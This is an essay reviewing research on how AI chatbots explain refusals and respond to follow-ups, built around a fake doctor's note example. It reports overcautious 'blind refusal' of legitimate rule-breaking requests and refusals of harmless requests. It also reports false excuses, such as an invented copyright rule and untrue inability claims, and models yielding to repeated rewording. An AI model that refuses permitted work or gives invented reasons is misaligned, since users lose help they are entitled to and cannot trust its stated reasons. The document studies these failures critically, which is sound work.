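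"I can't" may mean that the speaker lacks the ability, isn't permitted, or thinks the act would be wrong. When a friend says "I can't sign that", the listener can rule out the first meaning because he knows the friend can hold a pen. A user knows less about what a chatbot can do, since its abilities change with every release. If it says "I can't write a doctor's note", the user might look for a more capable tool, look for one with looser rules, or reconsider the plan, depending on which meaning he assumes.

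In *Cannot or Should Not?*, von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024) built an early classification of AI refusals around this ambiguity. Their "cannot" categories include missing skills, missing information and requests that make no sense. Their "should not" categories include illegality, privacy, dangerous information and instructions from the business that deployed the model. They also considered a category for ethics, because many refusals appealed to it, but dropped it because it overlapped too much with the others. Li and colleagues later treated ethics as a separate reason and found it in 70% of refusals.

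Sometimes both kinds of reason apply. Von Recum and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a graphic image from a model that can't make images and has rules against graphic content. If the model mentions only the missing ability, the user may ask for a graphic description instead and get a second refusal. The rule against graphic content is the more useful reason to give, because it would still apply if the model could make images.

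Readers often can't tell the reason for a refusal. Von Recum and colleagues collected 8,650 refusals from public datasets that developers use to train models, and had four people independently sort about 500 of them into categories. All four chose the same single category in only 27% of cases. In 10%, they chose four or more categories between them, often because the refusal was vague and they had to infer the reason from the request.

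The team deliberately picked unusual refusals for this test, yet at least three of the four people agreed on a category in more than 70% of cases, so ordinary refusals are probably clearer. But the four chose from a list of categories, which users don't have. Also, a model that learns from vague refusals will probably write vague refusals.

### Five ways to explain the same refusal

A chatbot that won't write the man's note could give him any of four kinds of reason, or none:

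| Reason | Reply to the man | Whom it blames | What he can do next | When it is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | "I'm not able to write medical letters." | Nobody | Try a more capable tool | If the model can't produce such a letter |
| Policy | "The rules I work under don't allow fake medical documents." | Whoever set the rules | Read the rules, dispute them or go elsewhere | If the rule exists and covers his request |
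| Ethics | "That would be forgery, and it would deceive your employer." | The man, at least by implication | Drop the request or correct the facts | If the description of the act is right |
| Uncertainty | "I don't know whether a doctor has seen you, so I can't write this." | Nobody, though it can sound like suspicion | Supply the missing fact | If the fact is unknown and could change the reply |
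| None | "I can't write that note." | Nobody openly | Guess the reason or ask for it | If "can't" doesn't falsely suggest inability |

The inability reply is false, because a model that can write to his manager can also write a paragraph in the style of a doctor. It is true, though, that the chatbot can't examine him, so nothing it writes would be a genuine doctor's note. This is the basis for the considerate reply's statement that the note "has to come from a doctor who has seen you". Strictly, that explains only why he can't have a genuine note, and he asked for a fake one, but most people would infer that the chatbot won't write a fake.

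A policy reason is the same type of excuse as the soldier's appeal to orders. Scott and Lyman point out that organizations give their staff such accounts to use with clients, who find them at least reasonable because everybody knows that employees follow rules. These accounts fail when the matter is serious enough, as they did at the Nazi war crimes trials. For a chatbot, a policy reason may also be close to literally true, since its developers wrote rules about what it should refuse and trained it to follow them.

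The weakness of a policy reason is that it doesn't explain why the rule exists. Scott and Lyman describe a strategy they call referral, in which a person who doesn't want to explain directs the questioner to someone better placed to answer. A chatbot can do this by linking to the published rule, so that the man can check it and complain to a human being. The designers must make sure that the rule is real, because a language model can invent one easily. (The Llama model that blamed copyright for its missing links had invented its reason.)

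When a chatbot refuses to forge a doctor's signature, its ethical reason can contain two claims. The user can check "That would be forgery," which describes the act, but not "I think that's wrong," which describes the chatbot. Philosophers disagree about whether a language model has beliefs at all, but the claim about forgery is true either way. It can also be true without being what caused the model to refuse. Designers can check whether a reason describes the request accurately much more easily than whether it caused the refusal, so reasons about the request are safer.

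The AI could honestly give uncertainty as its reason if the user had asked only for "a doctor's note" and hadn't mentioned whether he was ill. Since he asked for a fake one, claiming to be uncertain would be a pretence, and he would rightly find it odd.

A chatbot that withholds its reason for declining can still admit that it has one. Scott and Lyman use the term "mystification" for cases where a person concedes that they haven't done what was expected but won't explain why, as when a student hurrying to class says "It's a long story." Anthropic's guidance allows something similar, since Claude must be open about declining but doesn't have to give its reasons. Saying "I can't help with this, and I can't go into why" will annoy many users, but it is more honest than inventing an excuse.

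### Whether reasons make refusals acceptable

Nahar and colleagues measured how much a reason improves a refusal. Each of their 599 American participants read 18 AI responses to general-knowledge questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. Some responses were true and some were false. In four of the five groups, some were refusals that read "I'm unable to answer that question." Participants in two of these groups saw two refusals each, and those in the other two saw four. In one group of each pair, the refusals added that the AI had found too little relevant information or conflicting information.

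Participants rated their satisfaction with each response from 1 to 5. The average ratings for the refusals were:

| Refusals among the 18 responses | Without a reason | With a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| Four | 1.24 | 1.41 |

The improvement was statistically significant when refusals were rare but not when they were frequent. Even the best of these ratings was low. In every group that saw refusals, participants were most satisfied with true answers, then false answers, then refusals, although they rated false answers as less accurate than true ones. On average, true and false answers alike scored nearly two points higher than refusals.

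Participants rated the answers of an AI that sometimes refused as no more accurate than those of one that always answered. Across all 18 responses, average satisfaction was 3.21 in the group that saw two explained refusals and 3.38 in the group that saw none, a barely significant difference. The groups' overall opinions of the AI didn't differ, except that participants who strongly disliked uncertainty preferred the AI that never refused. These participants were also worse than others at telling true answers from false ones.

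Nahar and colleagues didn't establish why reasons stopped helping when refusals were frequent, but Scott and Lyman suggest one explanation. They argue that people accept an accident as an excuse because accidents are rare, so someone who blames traffic every morning soon loses credibility. "I couldn't find sufficient relevant information" may lose credibility with repetition too. A policy reason might stay credible longer, because people expect a rule to apply every time.

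The experiment can't test that idea, because all its refusals concerned missing knowledge. None involved a harmful request, a company rule or criticism of the user. The reason given to the man with the form would concern his own conduct, and if it made him feel accused, it might lower his satisfaction instead of raising it.

The ratings also can't show whether users value true reasons. The researchers themselves assigned the two reasons to questions, so the reasons didn't reflect what any model had found, and participants still preferred refusals that included them. A developer who trained a model on such ratings would reward reasons for sounding plausible. Nahar and colleagues warn that such ratings could also teach a model to guess. They imagine a user who asks for the capital of Pennsylvania in 1850 and prefers the wrong answer, "State College", to the model admitting it isn't confident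 enough to answer.

### An excuse that writers could check

The participants in another study had better grounds for doubting the reasons they received. Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compliance*, wanted to know whether an AI that turned down harmless requests could make creative writers think about how much they relied on it. They asked 22 writers to bring requests from their own work, such as outlining a story or improving a passage. GPT-4o first handled these requests as usual. It then refused them, following the researchers' instructions, and each refusal had three parts:

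- an inability reason, for example that an AI has no human experience to draw on
- an opinion that asking an AI for this was inappropriate
- three other things to do, such as visiting a café for inspiration, with the benefits of each

The inability reason was literally false, since the model had just done the work. Some writers accepted it anyway, apparently as a statement about quality. One of them had asked for feedback on a story about a real religion, and the refusal made this writer think the AI might steer the story towards something readers wouldn't like. Writers accepted the reason less readily for tasks they considered technical, such as correcting grammar or looking up facts, because they expected a computer to be good at them.

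The writers disagreed about the AI giving an opinion as its reason. Those who wanted a tool preferred the inability reason, which one called "objective" and another "humbler", and some heard the opinion as "scolding". Some who wanted a collaborator found the same kind of opinion "caring". The writers agreed more about structure, and wanted both an explanation and an alternative. The doctors who ruled out antibiotics and also suggested a way to relieve the symptoms had given parents the same combination.

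Qin and colleagues put all three parts in every refusal and told participants to expect refusals, so the study can't show how much each part contributed or how an unsuspecting user would react. It does suggest that a user can accept an inability reason that is literally false if they read it generously. A writing tool could avoid that risk by truthfully explaining that its designers had set it to leave outlines to the writer, and it could still suggest the café.

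### When the rule is unjust

An ethical reason for refusing is sound only if the judgement behind it is sound. Pattison and colleagues use the term "blind refusal" for a model's tendency to decline to help people break rules, whether or not the rules are defensible. Besides the journalist facing a censor, they describe people trying to get round a housing policy that discriminates against families and a workplace rule that the employer changed retroactively. Models declined about three quarters of such requests. They helped most often (33% of cases) when the authority behind the rule was illegitimate, and least often (23%) when the rule was sound but the user had a good reason to be an exception.

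The models often seemed to recognise the problem but declined anyway. They considered whether the rule deserved obedience in 57.5% of these cases, compared with 4.5% of cases in which the rule was fair. That makes some of their reasons hard to believe. If a chatbot agrees with a tenant that a rule is unjust, then declines on the grounds that breaking rules is wrong, its reason no longer supports the refusal. The more truthful reason might be that its developers trained it to avoid rule-breaking.

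Some refusals had better grounds, such as a harm that didn't depend on the rule. About 70% of the unhelpful replies mentioned a harm of this kind, such as legal trouble for the user, according to the study's AI judge, although Pattison and colleagues think this figure is too high. A model can also truthfully cite uncertainty, because it has heard only one side. The team kept only cases in which an impartial reader would immediately see the injustice, but that reader had to take the user's story as true. The team reports in a newsletter about the study that Claude and Gemini often considered whether the user could be trusted.

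A chatbot can honestly reply, "If it happened as you describe, the rule is unfair, but I can't check." That isn't always enough to justify refusing, because a chatbot can't check most of what users tell it and helps them anyway. Doubt about a user's story justifies a refusal only when helping would do real harm if the story were false.

Making models more willing to help would not by itself fix blind refusal. Grok 4 helped with 58% of the requests to get round bad rules, while the GPT-5.4 models helped with at most 11%. But Grok 4 also helped with a third of the requests to get round fair rules, so it refused less without being much better at recognising when a refusal was justified.

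The choice of reason also matters for the man with the blank form. If the chatbot declines because his employer requires a genuine note, he can reply that the requirement is absurd, and he may be right. That reply doesn't address the fact that the note would falsely claim a doctor had seen him, so the chatbot can decline for that reason and then agree that the rule is silly.

### How much to explain

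If a chatbot reports exactly which part of a request led it to refuse, a dishonest user learns what to leave out next time. But an honest user needs some of the same information to correct a misunderstanding. A reasonable compromise is to name the kind of thing the chatbot won't produce, such as fake medical documents, without describing how it recognises such requests.

An AI that gives a detailed reason can also accuse somebody who has done nothing wrong. Suppose a surgery's manager asks for a sick-note template and the chatbot mistakes her for a forger. Replying "That would be forgery" would insult her. "I can't write a note for a patient no doctor has seen" states the limit without claiming that her request crosses it, and she can answer that a doctor will see each patient and fill in the details. If the user really is a forger, the second reply declines just as clearly.

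The amount of explanation should also depend on what the user stands to lose. Scott and Lyman observe that an account fails when the event is too serious for it. Carelessness might excuse letting a pet turtle drown, but not letting a baby drown. "My guidelines don't allow it" is probably enough for a user who wanted a tasteless joke, but it would be a terrible answer to a parent asking whether the tablets a child has just swallowed are dangerous.

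The man stands to lose a day's pay and possibly some goodwill at work, so one sentence of explanation is enough: "I can't write this note, because it would claim that a doctor saw you when none did." He can check that reason against what he already knows, and he can see from it that a more capable chatbot wouldn't solve his problem. It implies that he asked for something false, which the no-fault version avoided, but it contains no comment on his character or warning about his job.

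## What happens after the refusal

When Marcia let Donny know that she couldn't help him, he said he would call somebody else and dropped the request. Other people ask why, explain that they meant something different, or rephrase the request. A chatbot has to respond to whatever the user writes next, so its designers need to plan for the whole exchange.

These later turns matter most when the refusal was a mistake. The surgery manager who wants a sick-note template is a good test case, because her request is harmless but a chatbot could easily mistake her for a forger.

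### Asking before refusing

In *Repair after Next Turn*, Schegloff (1992) describes a visiting researcher, Marty, who asks the receptionist, Loes, whether she has a calendar. She says yes and reaches for the one on her desk. He then asks whether she has one that hangs on the wall, and she says, "Oh, you want one." She had thought he needed to look something up. An insert sequence would have prevented the mix-up, since Loes could have asked "To keep?" before reaching for the calendar.

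A chatbot can ask the manager, "Is this a blank form for your doctors to fill in?" If she says yes, it can write the template. The man with the blank form has already said he wants a forgery, so asking him this would be pointless.

Chatbots seldom ask for clarification. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) examined logs from ChatGPT and Bing Chat and found clarification in 2% of the chatbots' turns and 6% of the users'. They regard this as a failing, but people playing the assistant in a comparison set also clarified in only 2% of turns. A more telling difference is that users corrected the assistant or reworded their request in about 23% of turns with chatbots, compared with about 7% with human assistants. The tasks differed, so the comparison is rough.

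Models can often tell that a question is unclear even when they don't ask about it. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 factual questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, has a different answer for each film version. Most models recognized well over half of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge whether they were ambiguous, but almost always picked one meaning when asked to answer them. The Claude models asked for clarification most often, but for at most about 5% of the ambiguous questions. All ten models are old, and a wrong answer to questions like these does little harm.

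Developers can prompt models to ask more clarifying questions. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) tested 13 models with different system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. Prompts that told models to clarify unclear requests raised the share of clarifying replies from 32.3% to 47.4%. Both figures look high compared with those in the other studies. A small model labeled the replies without seeing the requests, and a human rater agreed with only 69% of a sample of 105 labels, so the increase is more believable than the rates themselves.

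The same prompts didn't make the models' refusals better at separating unsafe requests from safe ones. But that analysis counted a model's question about an unsafe request as a failure to refuse. It also stopped before users could reply, so it can't show whether their answers would have helped the models decide.

Clarifying questions also change how people treat the answer that follows. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people made everyday decisions with an AI, such as choosing a smart lock and arranging its installation. Half first answered two clarifying questions. They felt better understood and more satisfied than the others, but they spent less time checking the answers and more often accepted ones that broke a stated requirement, such as an installation deadline. They were especially likely to accept errors in parts of the task that the questions had covered.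 A manager who has just explained what her template is for may likewise fail to notice that it has no space for a signature.

A chatbot can sometimes avoid the extra turn by answering more than one reading of a request. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) trained models to list a request's possible meanings and answer each one. They tested this on question answering and on translating sentences into formal queries, not on refusals. The chatbot could give the manager the template and add that it can't complete one for a patient no doctor has seen. This is quicker than asking a question, though the added sentence may strike her as oddly suspicious.

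### "No, I meant"

If the chatbot refuses without asking, the manager can still correct it. Schegloff calls this third position repair, because the correction comes third, after the misunderstood turn and the reply that reveals the misunderstanding. In one of his recordings, Annie, the press officer at a civil defense headquarters, asks the chief engineer which ones are closed and which are open. He starts pointing out shelters. "I don't mean on the shelters, I mean on the roads," she says. He answers "Oh!" and turns to the roads.

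Such corrections have up to four parts, nearly always in the same order:

1. A word such as "no" signals that a correction is coming.
2. If the other person has taken the first turn as a complaint and apologized or made an excuse, the speaker accepts this ("that's okay").
3. The speaker rejects the misreading ("I don't mean on the shelters").
4. The speaker puts the original turn right, usually starting with "I mean".

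Speakers often leave some parts out, as Annie did with the first two. Schegloff points out that after the "no," which can look like disagreement, the speaker fixes their own earlier words and doesn't dispute the other person's. When the manager types "No, I mean a blank one for our doctors," a chatbot should treat this as a clearer version of her request, not as an argument against its refusal.

Like the engineer, the chatbot should then briefly acknowledge the correction and answer the question. A long apology would give the user more work. In another of Schegloff's recordings, Bonnie mentions that people keep answering "maybe" to her New Year's Eve party invitation, and Jim, who has just done the same, apologizes. She then has to tell him "No, that's okay" and explain that the party was a late idea.

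The manager can correct a misreading only if the chatbot says what it won't write. After a bare "I can't help with that", she may conclude that it has a rule against all medical paperwork. A refusal this vague keeps her from using third position repair, which Schegloff describes as the last opportunity that conversation regularly provides for catching a misunderstanding.

### "Why not?"

A user who can't see the reason for a refusal may ask why. Bolden and Robinson (2011), in *Soliciting Accounts With Why-Interrogatives in Conversation*, call "why" questions "Janus-faced". They request information but also suggest that the conduct in question may not be justified. If Bella had replied "Why not?" when Ann turned down the coffee, Ann might have heard it as curiosity or as a complaint.

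*Preference organization of sequence-initiating actions* (Robinson and Bolden, 2010) draws on English and Russian conversations. Speakers tend to hold back a request for an explanation when it criticizes the person being asked, much as they hold back a refusal. A speaker who doesn't hold it back sounds more hostile. But people ask without delay when the question expresses support, as some of these questions do. For example, a friend who hears about an unfair fine might say, "Why should you have to pay?"

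A chatbot can infer little from such timing, because a delay may only reflect typing, and someone who would hesitate to challenge a friend has less reason to hesitate with a machine. The chatbot should therefore answer the question without trying to guess the user's mood. It could tell the manager, "I took this for a note for somebody no doctor had seen. If your doctors will complete it, I can write the template." That reply works whether she is curious or annoyed, because it reveals the mistaken assumption and lets her correct it.

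If the chatbot responded only to the complaint, it might apologize and give in, or defend its refusal at greater length. Giving in would be wrong when the refusal was justified, and a longer defence wouldn't help the manager, whose request is still harmless.

### Whether a stated purpose changes the answer

Users get considerably more help when they explain their purpose. For *Useless but Safe?*, Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) built a test called CarryOnBench from 398 requests that look harmful but have a harmless purpose. In one, a user asks how to impersonate a public figure on social media and later explains that it is for a marketing course. A language model simulated the users in 5,970 conversations with 14 models, and another model checked the replies against a list of the information each user legitimately needed.

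| Condition | Share of the needed information supplied (range across models) |
|---|---|
| First reply, no purpose given | 10.5–37.6% |
| Single reply, purpose given at the start | 25.2–72.1% |
| Whole conversation, purpose explained later | 37.0–75.2% |
| Whole conversation, purpose never explained | 15.3–49.6% |

When users argued with the refusal or reworded the request, the replies scored 7.1 points below the model's average on the checklist, with no gain in safety. Zheng, Morgan and colleagues conclude that models penalize frustrated users. That may be too harsh, because their example of such a message ends by asking why the model won't help. A reply that gave the reason would have answered the question but earned no points on the checklist.

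The extra help came with more harmful replies. The share of conversations containing one rose from 7.9% at the first turn to 12.2% after users explained themselves for Claude Haiku 4.5, and from 9.4% to 65% for Qwen3-Next-80B. Some increase is likely in any longer conversation, since one harmful reply is enough to count, but length can't explain such a large gap between the two models. Evidently, a model can take a user's purpose into account without treating it as permission for everything. Conversations that began with an outright refusal ended up about as harmful as the rest.

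All the simulated users had honest purposes. A dishonest person could type the same words and would get the same answer, because the model has only those words to judge by.

### What users do next in real chats

Interviews such as those by Tang and colleagues record how a refusal feels, but chat logs are better evidence of what people do about it. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, sampled model replies from two large collections of real conversations. Fewer than 3% were refusals, and they were about as common before complaints as before praise or in a random sample. Most complaints were about poor answers.

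Refusals may still do harm that the log doesn't show, because a person who gives up and closes the window leaves no complaint. User praise is also a doubtful guide for training. Liu and colleagues noticed that users tended to praise models for not refusing inappropriate requests.

Some users start again instead of complaining. Among people with several sessions in the ChatGPT logs, Shaikh and colleagues found that 10.7% of sessions opened with a corrected or reworded version of something the same person had asked within the previous half hour. A user's turn had a 12% chance of being a correction or rewording overall, but a 30% chance if the turn before had been one. The logs mix refusals with every other kind of failure, so they don't measure how often people reword a request because a model declined it.

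### Asking again

Conversation analysts use the term "pursuit" for a further attempt to get the hoped-for response. The revised versions that people offer after a silence are one example. *Subsequent versions of invitations, offers, requests, and proposals* (Davidson, 1984) also covers those that follow an actual refusal. If the friend won't sign the form because of probation, the man might ask for help with the wording instead.

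The second request is ordinary. The man learned from the first refusal what the obstacle was, and he is now trying to remove it. The friend can judge whether he has, because the friend knows him and may know whether he was really ill. The friend is also dealing with only one man and can remember on Thursday what he said on Tuesday.

A chatbot can't check a new purpose that a user states, and it may have no memory of an earlier chat. It also serves an enormous number of people, so small weaknesses add up. If a model wrongly gives way to one reworded request in twenty, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is about 10% for two attempts and 64% for twenty. Real attempts aren't independent, but more attempts still raise the chance of success. Yielding to rewording therefore rewards persistence, and a dishonest user who keeps trying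 gets more than an honest user who accepts the first refusal.

Rewording a request sometimes exposes a mistaken refusal. A programmer who asks how to "kill" a frozen process may be refused, then ask how to "stop" it and get an answer. Both requests are for the same thing, so if the second should be answered, the first should be too, and the developer should fix the model so that it answers both. A request that should be refused should still be refused when only its wording changes.

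### New information, not pressure

A workable rule is that new information may change a chatbot's refusal, but repetition or pressure should not. To apply it, the chatbot first has to work out what the user's latest message adds.

| The user's next message | What it adds | What the chatbot should do |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects a misreading | What the request meant | Answer the corrected request |
| Gives a purpose | A claim it can't check | Help if the answer would do little harm should the claim be false |
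| Asks for something else | A new request | Judge that request separately |
| Asks "why not?" | A sign that the reason is missing or unclear | Give the reason and keep the decision |
| Rewords, repeats, flatters or insults | Nothing relevant | Keep the decision |

We can apply the rule to the man with the blank form, whose first message asks for a fake doctor's note for a day when he wasn't ill. The chatbot declines because no doctor saw him, and gives him a ready-to-send message asking his manager for unpaid leave.

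His second message is "Why not? It's only one day." The length of the absence doesn't affect the reason for refusing, so the answer stays the same. The chatbot can agree that a day is a small thing and add that the note would still say a doctor had seen him.

In his third message he asks for "just a short letter from the surgery", which is the same document under another name. The chatbot should say so and keep to its decision, but it doesn't need to repeat its earlier reply. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that refusals repeated word for word lead to an "interactional dead end", in which the user either escalates or leaves. It recommends following a refusal by acknowledging the user's view or offering a constructive next step. Here the chatbot could offer to make the message to his manager shorter or less formal.

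Fourth, he writes that he was ill, saw a doctor that afternoon and has lost the note. This is new information, although it contradicts what he said at the start. The chatbot can draft a request to the surgery for a copy, though it still doesn't write the note itself. It doesn't have to decide whether he is telling the truth, because the surgery will check its records and a false story won't get him a note.

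The rule also helps when the user is the one declining. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) covers 2,550 conversations in which users who had mentioned suicidal thoughts turned down suggestions of outside help. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always dropped the suggestion after one refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash usually kept making it through all ten refusals. Across the 17 chatbots, 27.4% of conversations still included a referral after the tenth.

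A user who says "No thanks" to a referral may still be in danger, so a chatbot that drops the subject for good gives one refusal too much weight. Repeating the same telephone number ten times is hardly better and may drive the person away. In one of the conversations, Claude Opus 5 stopped recommending outside help but asked about the user's safety. This is a sensible middle course if the chatbot raises the referral again when the user's answers suggest greater danger.

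### Ending the conversation

People usually end a conversation together. One of them says "well" or "okay" and adds nothing new, which gives the other a chance to bring up anything left over. If neither does, they say goodbye. But the other person can misread the attempt to close. In a phone call that Schegloff quotes, Portia starts to end the call by telling her sister Agnes that she will probably see her one of these days. Agnes takes this as a complaint about a missed visit and starts making excuses, so Portia has to explain that she isn't asking her to come.

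A chatbot user can leave without a word, and nobody will mind. If a user writes "OK, forget it" after a refusal, the chatbot should let them go without making another offer, because another offer would invite them to keep talking after they have tried to stop.

Some chatbots can also end a conversation themselves. In August 2025 Anthropic gave this ability to Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 in its consumer apps, for rare cases of persistent abuse or repeated requests for seriously harmful material. Anthropic described it as a last resort after attempts to redirect the user had failed, though Claude could also end a chat when the user asked it to. Claude was not to end a chat if someone might be about to harm themselves or another person. Anthropic added the ability mainly as a precaution in case the models' welfare matters. *Swearing at ChatGPT or Claude?* (Caddy, 2026) reports that the company has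 since introduced rules against being cruel to Claude.

Refusing a request and leaving the chat are separate choices. *The LLM Has Left The Chat* (2025) examined when models choose to leave, which it calls bailing. The researchers looked for prompts that would make a model refuse but stay, and those involving immediate danger to other people worked best. In one, a user has planted a bomb in a crowded building and wants help hiding the evidence, and a model that stays might still talk the user out of the bombing.

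When Claude ends a chat, the user can't add to it but can immediately open a new one, or edit an earlier message and continue from there. Ending the chat can therefore stop a stream of abuse, but the user can still ask again. Asking several times doesn't in itself make the man with the form abusive. If he asks once more, the chatbot can tell him in a sentence that its answer hasn't changed and that the message to his manager is ready to send.
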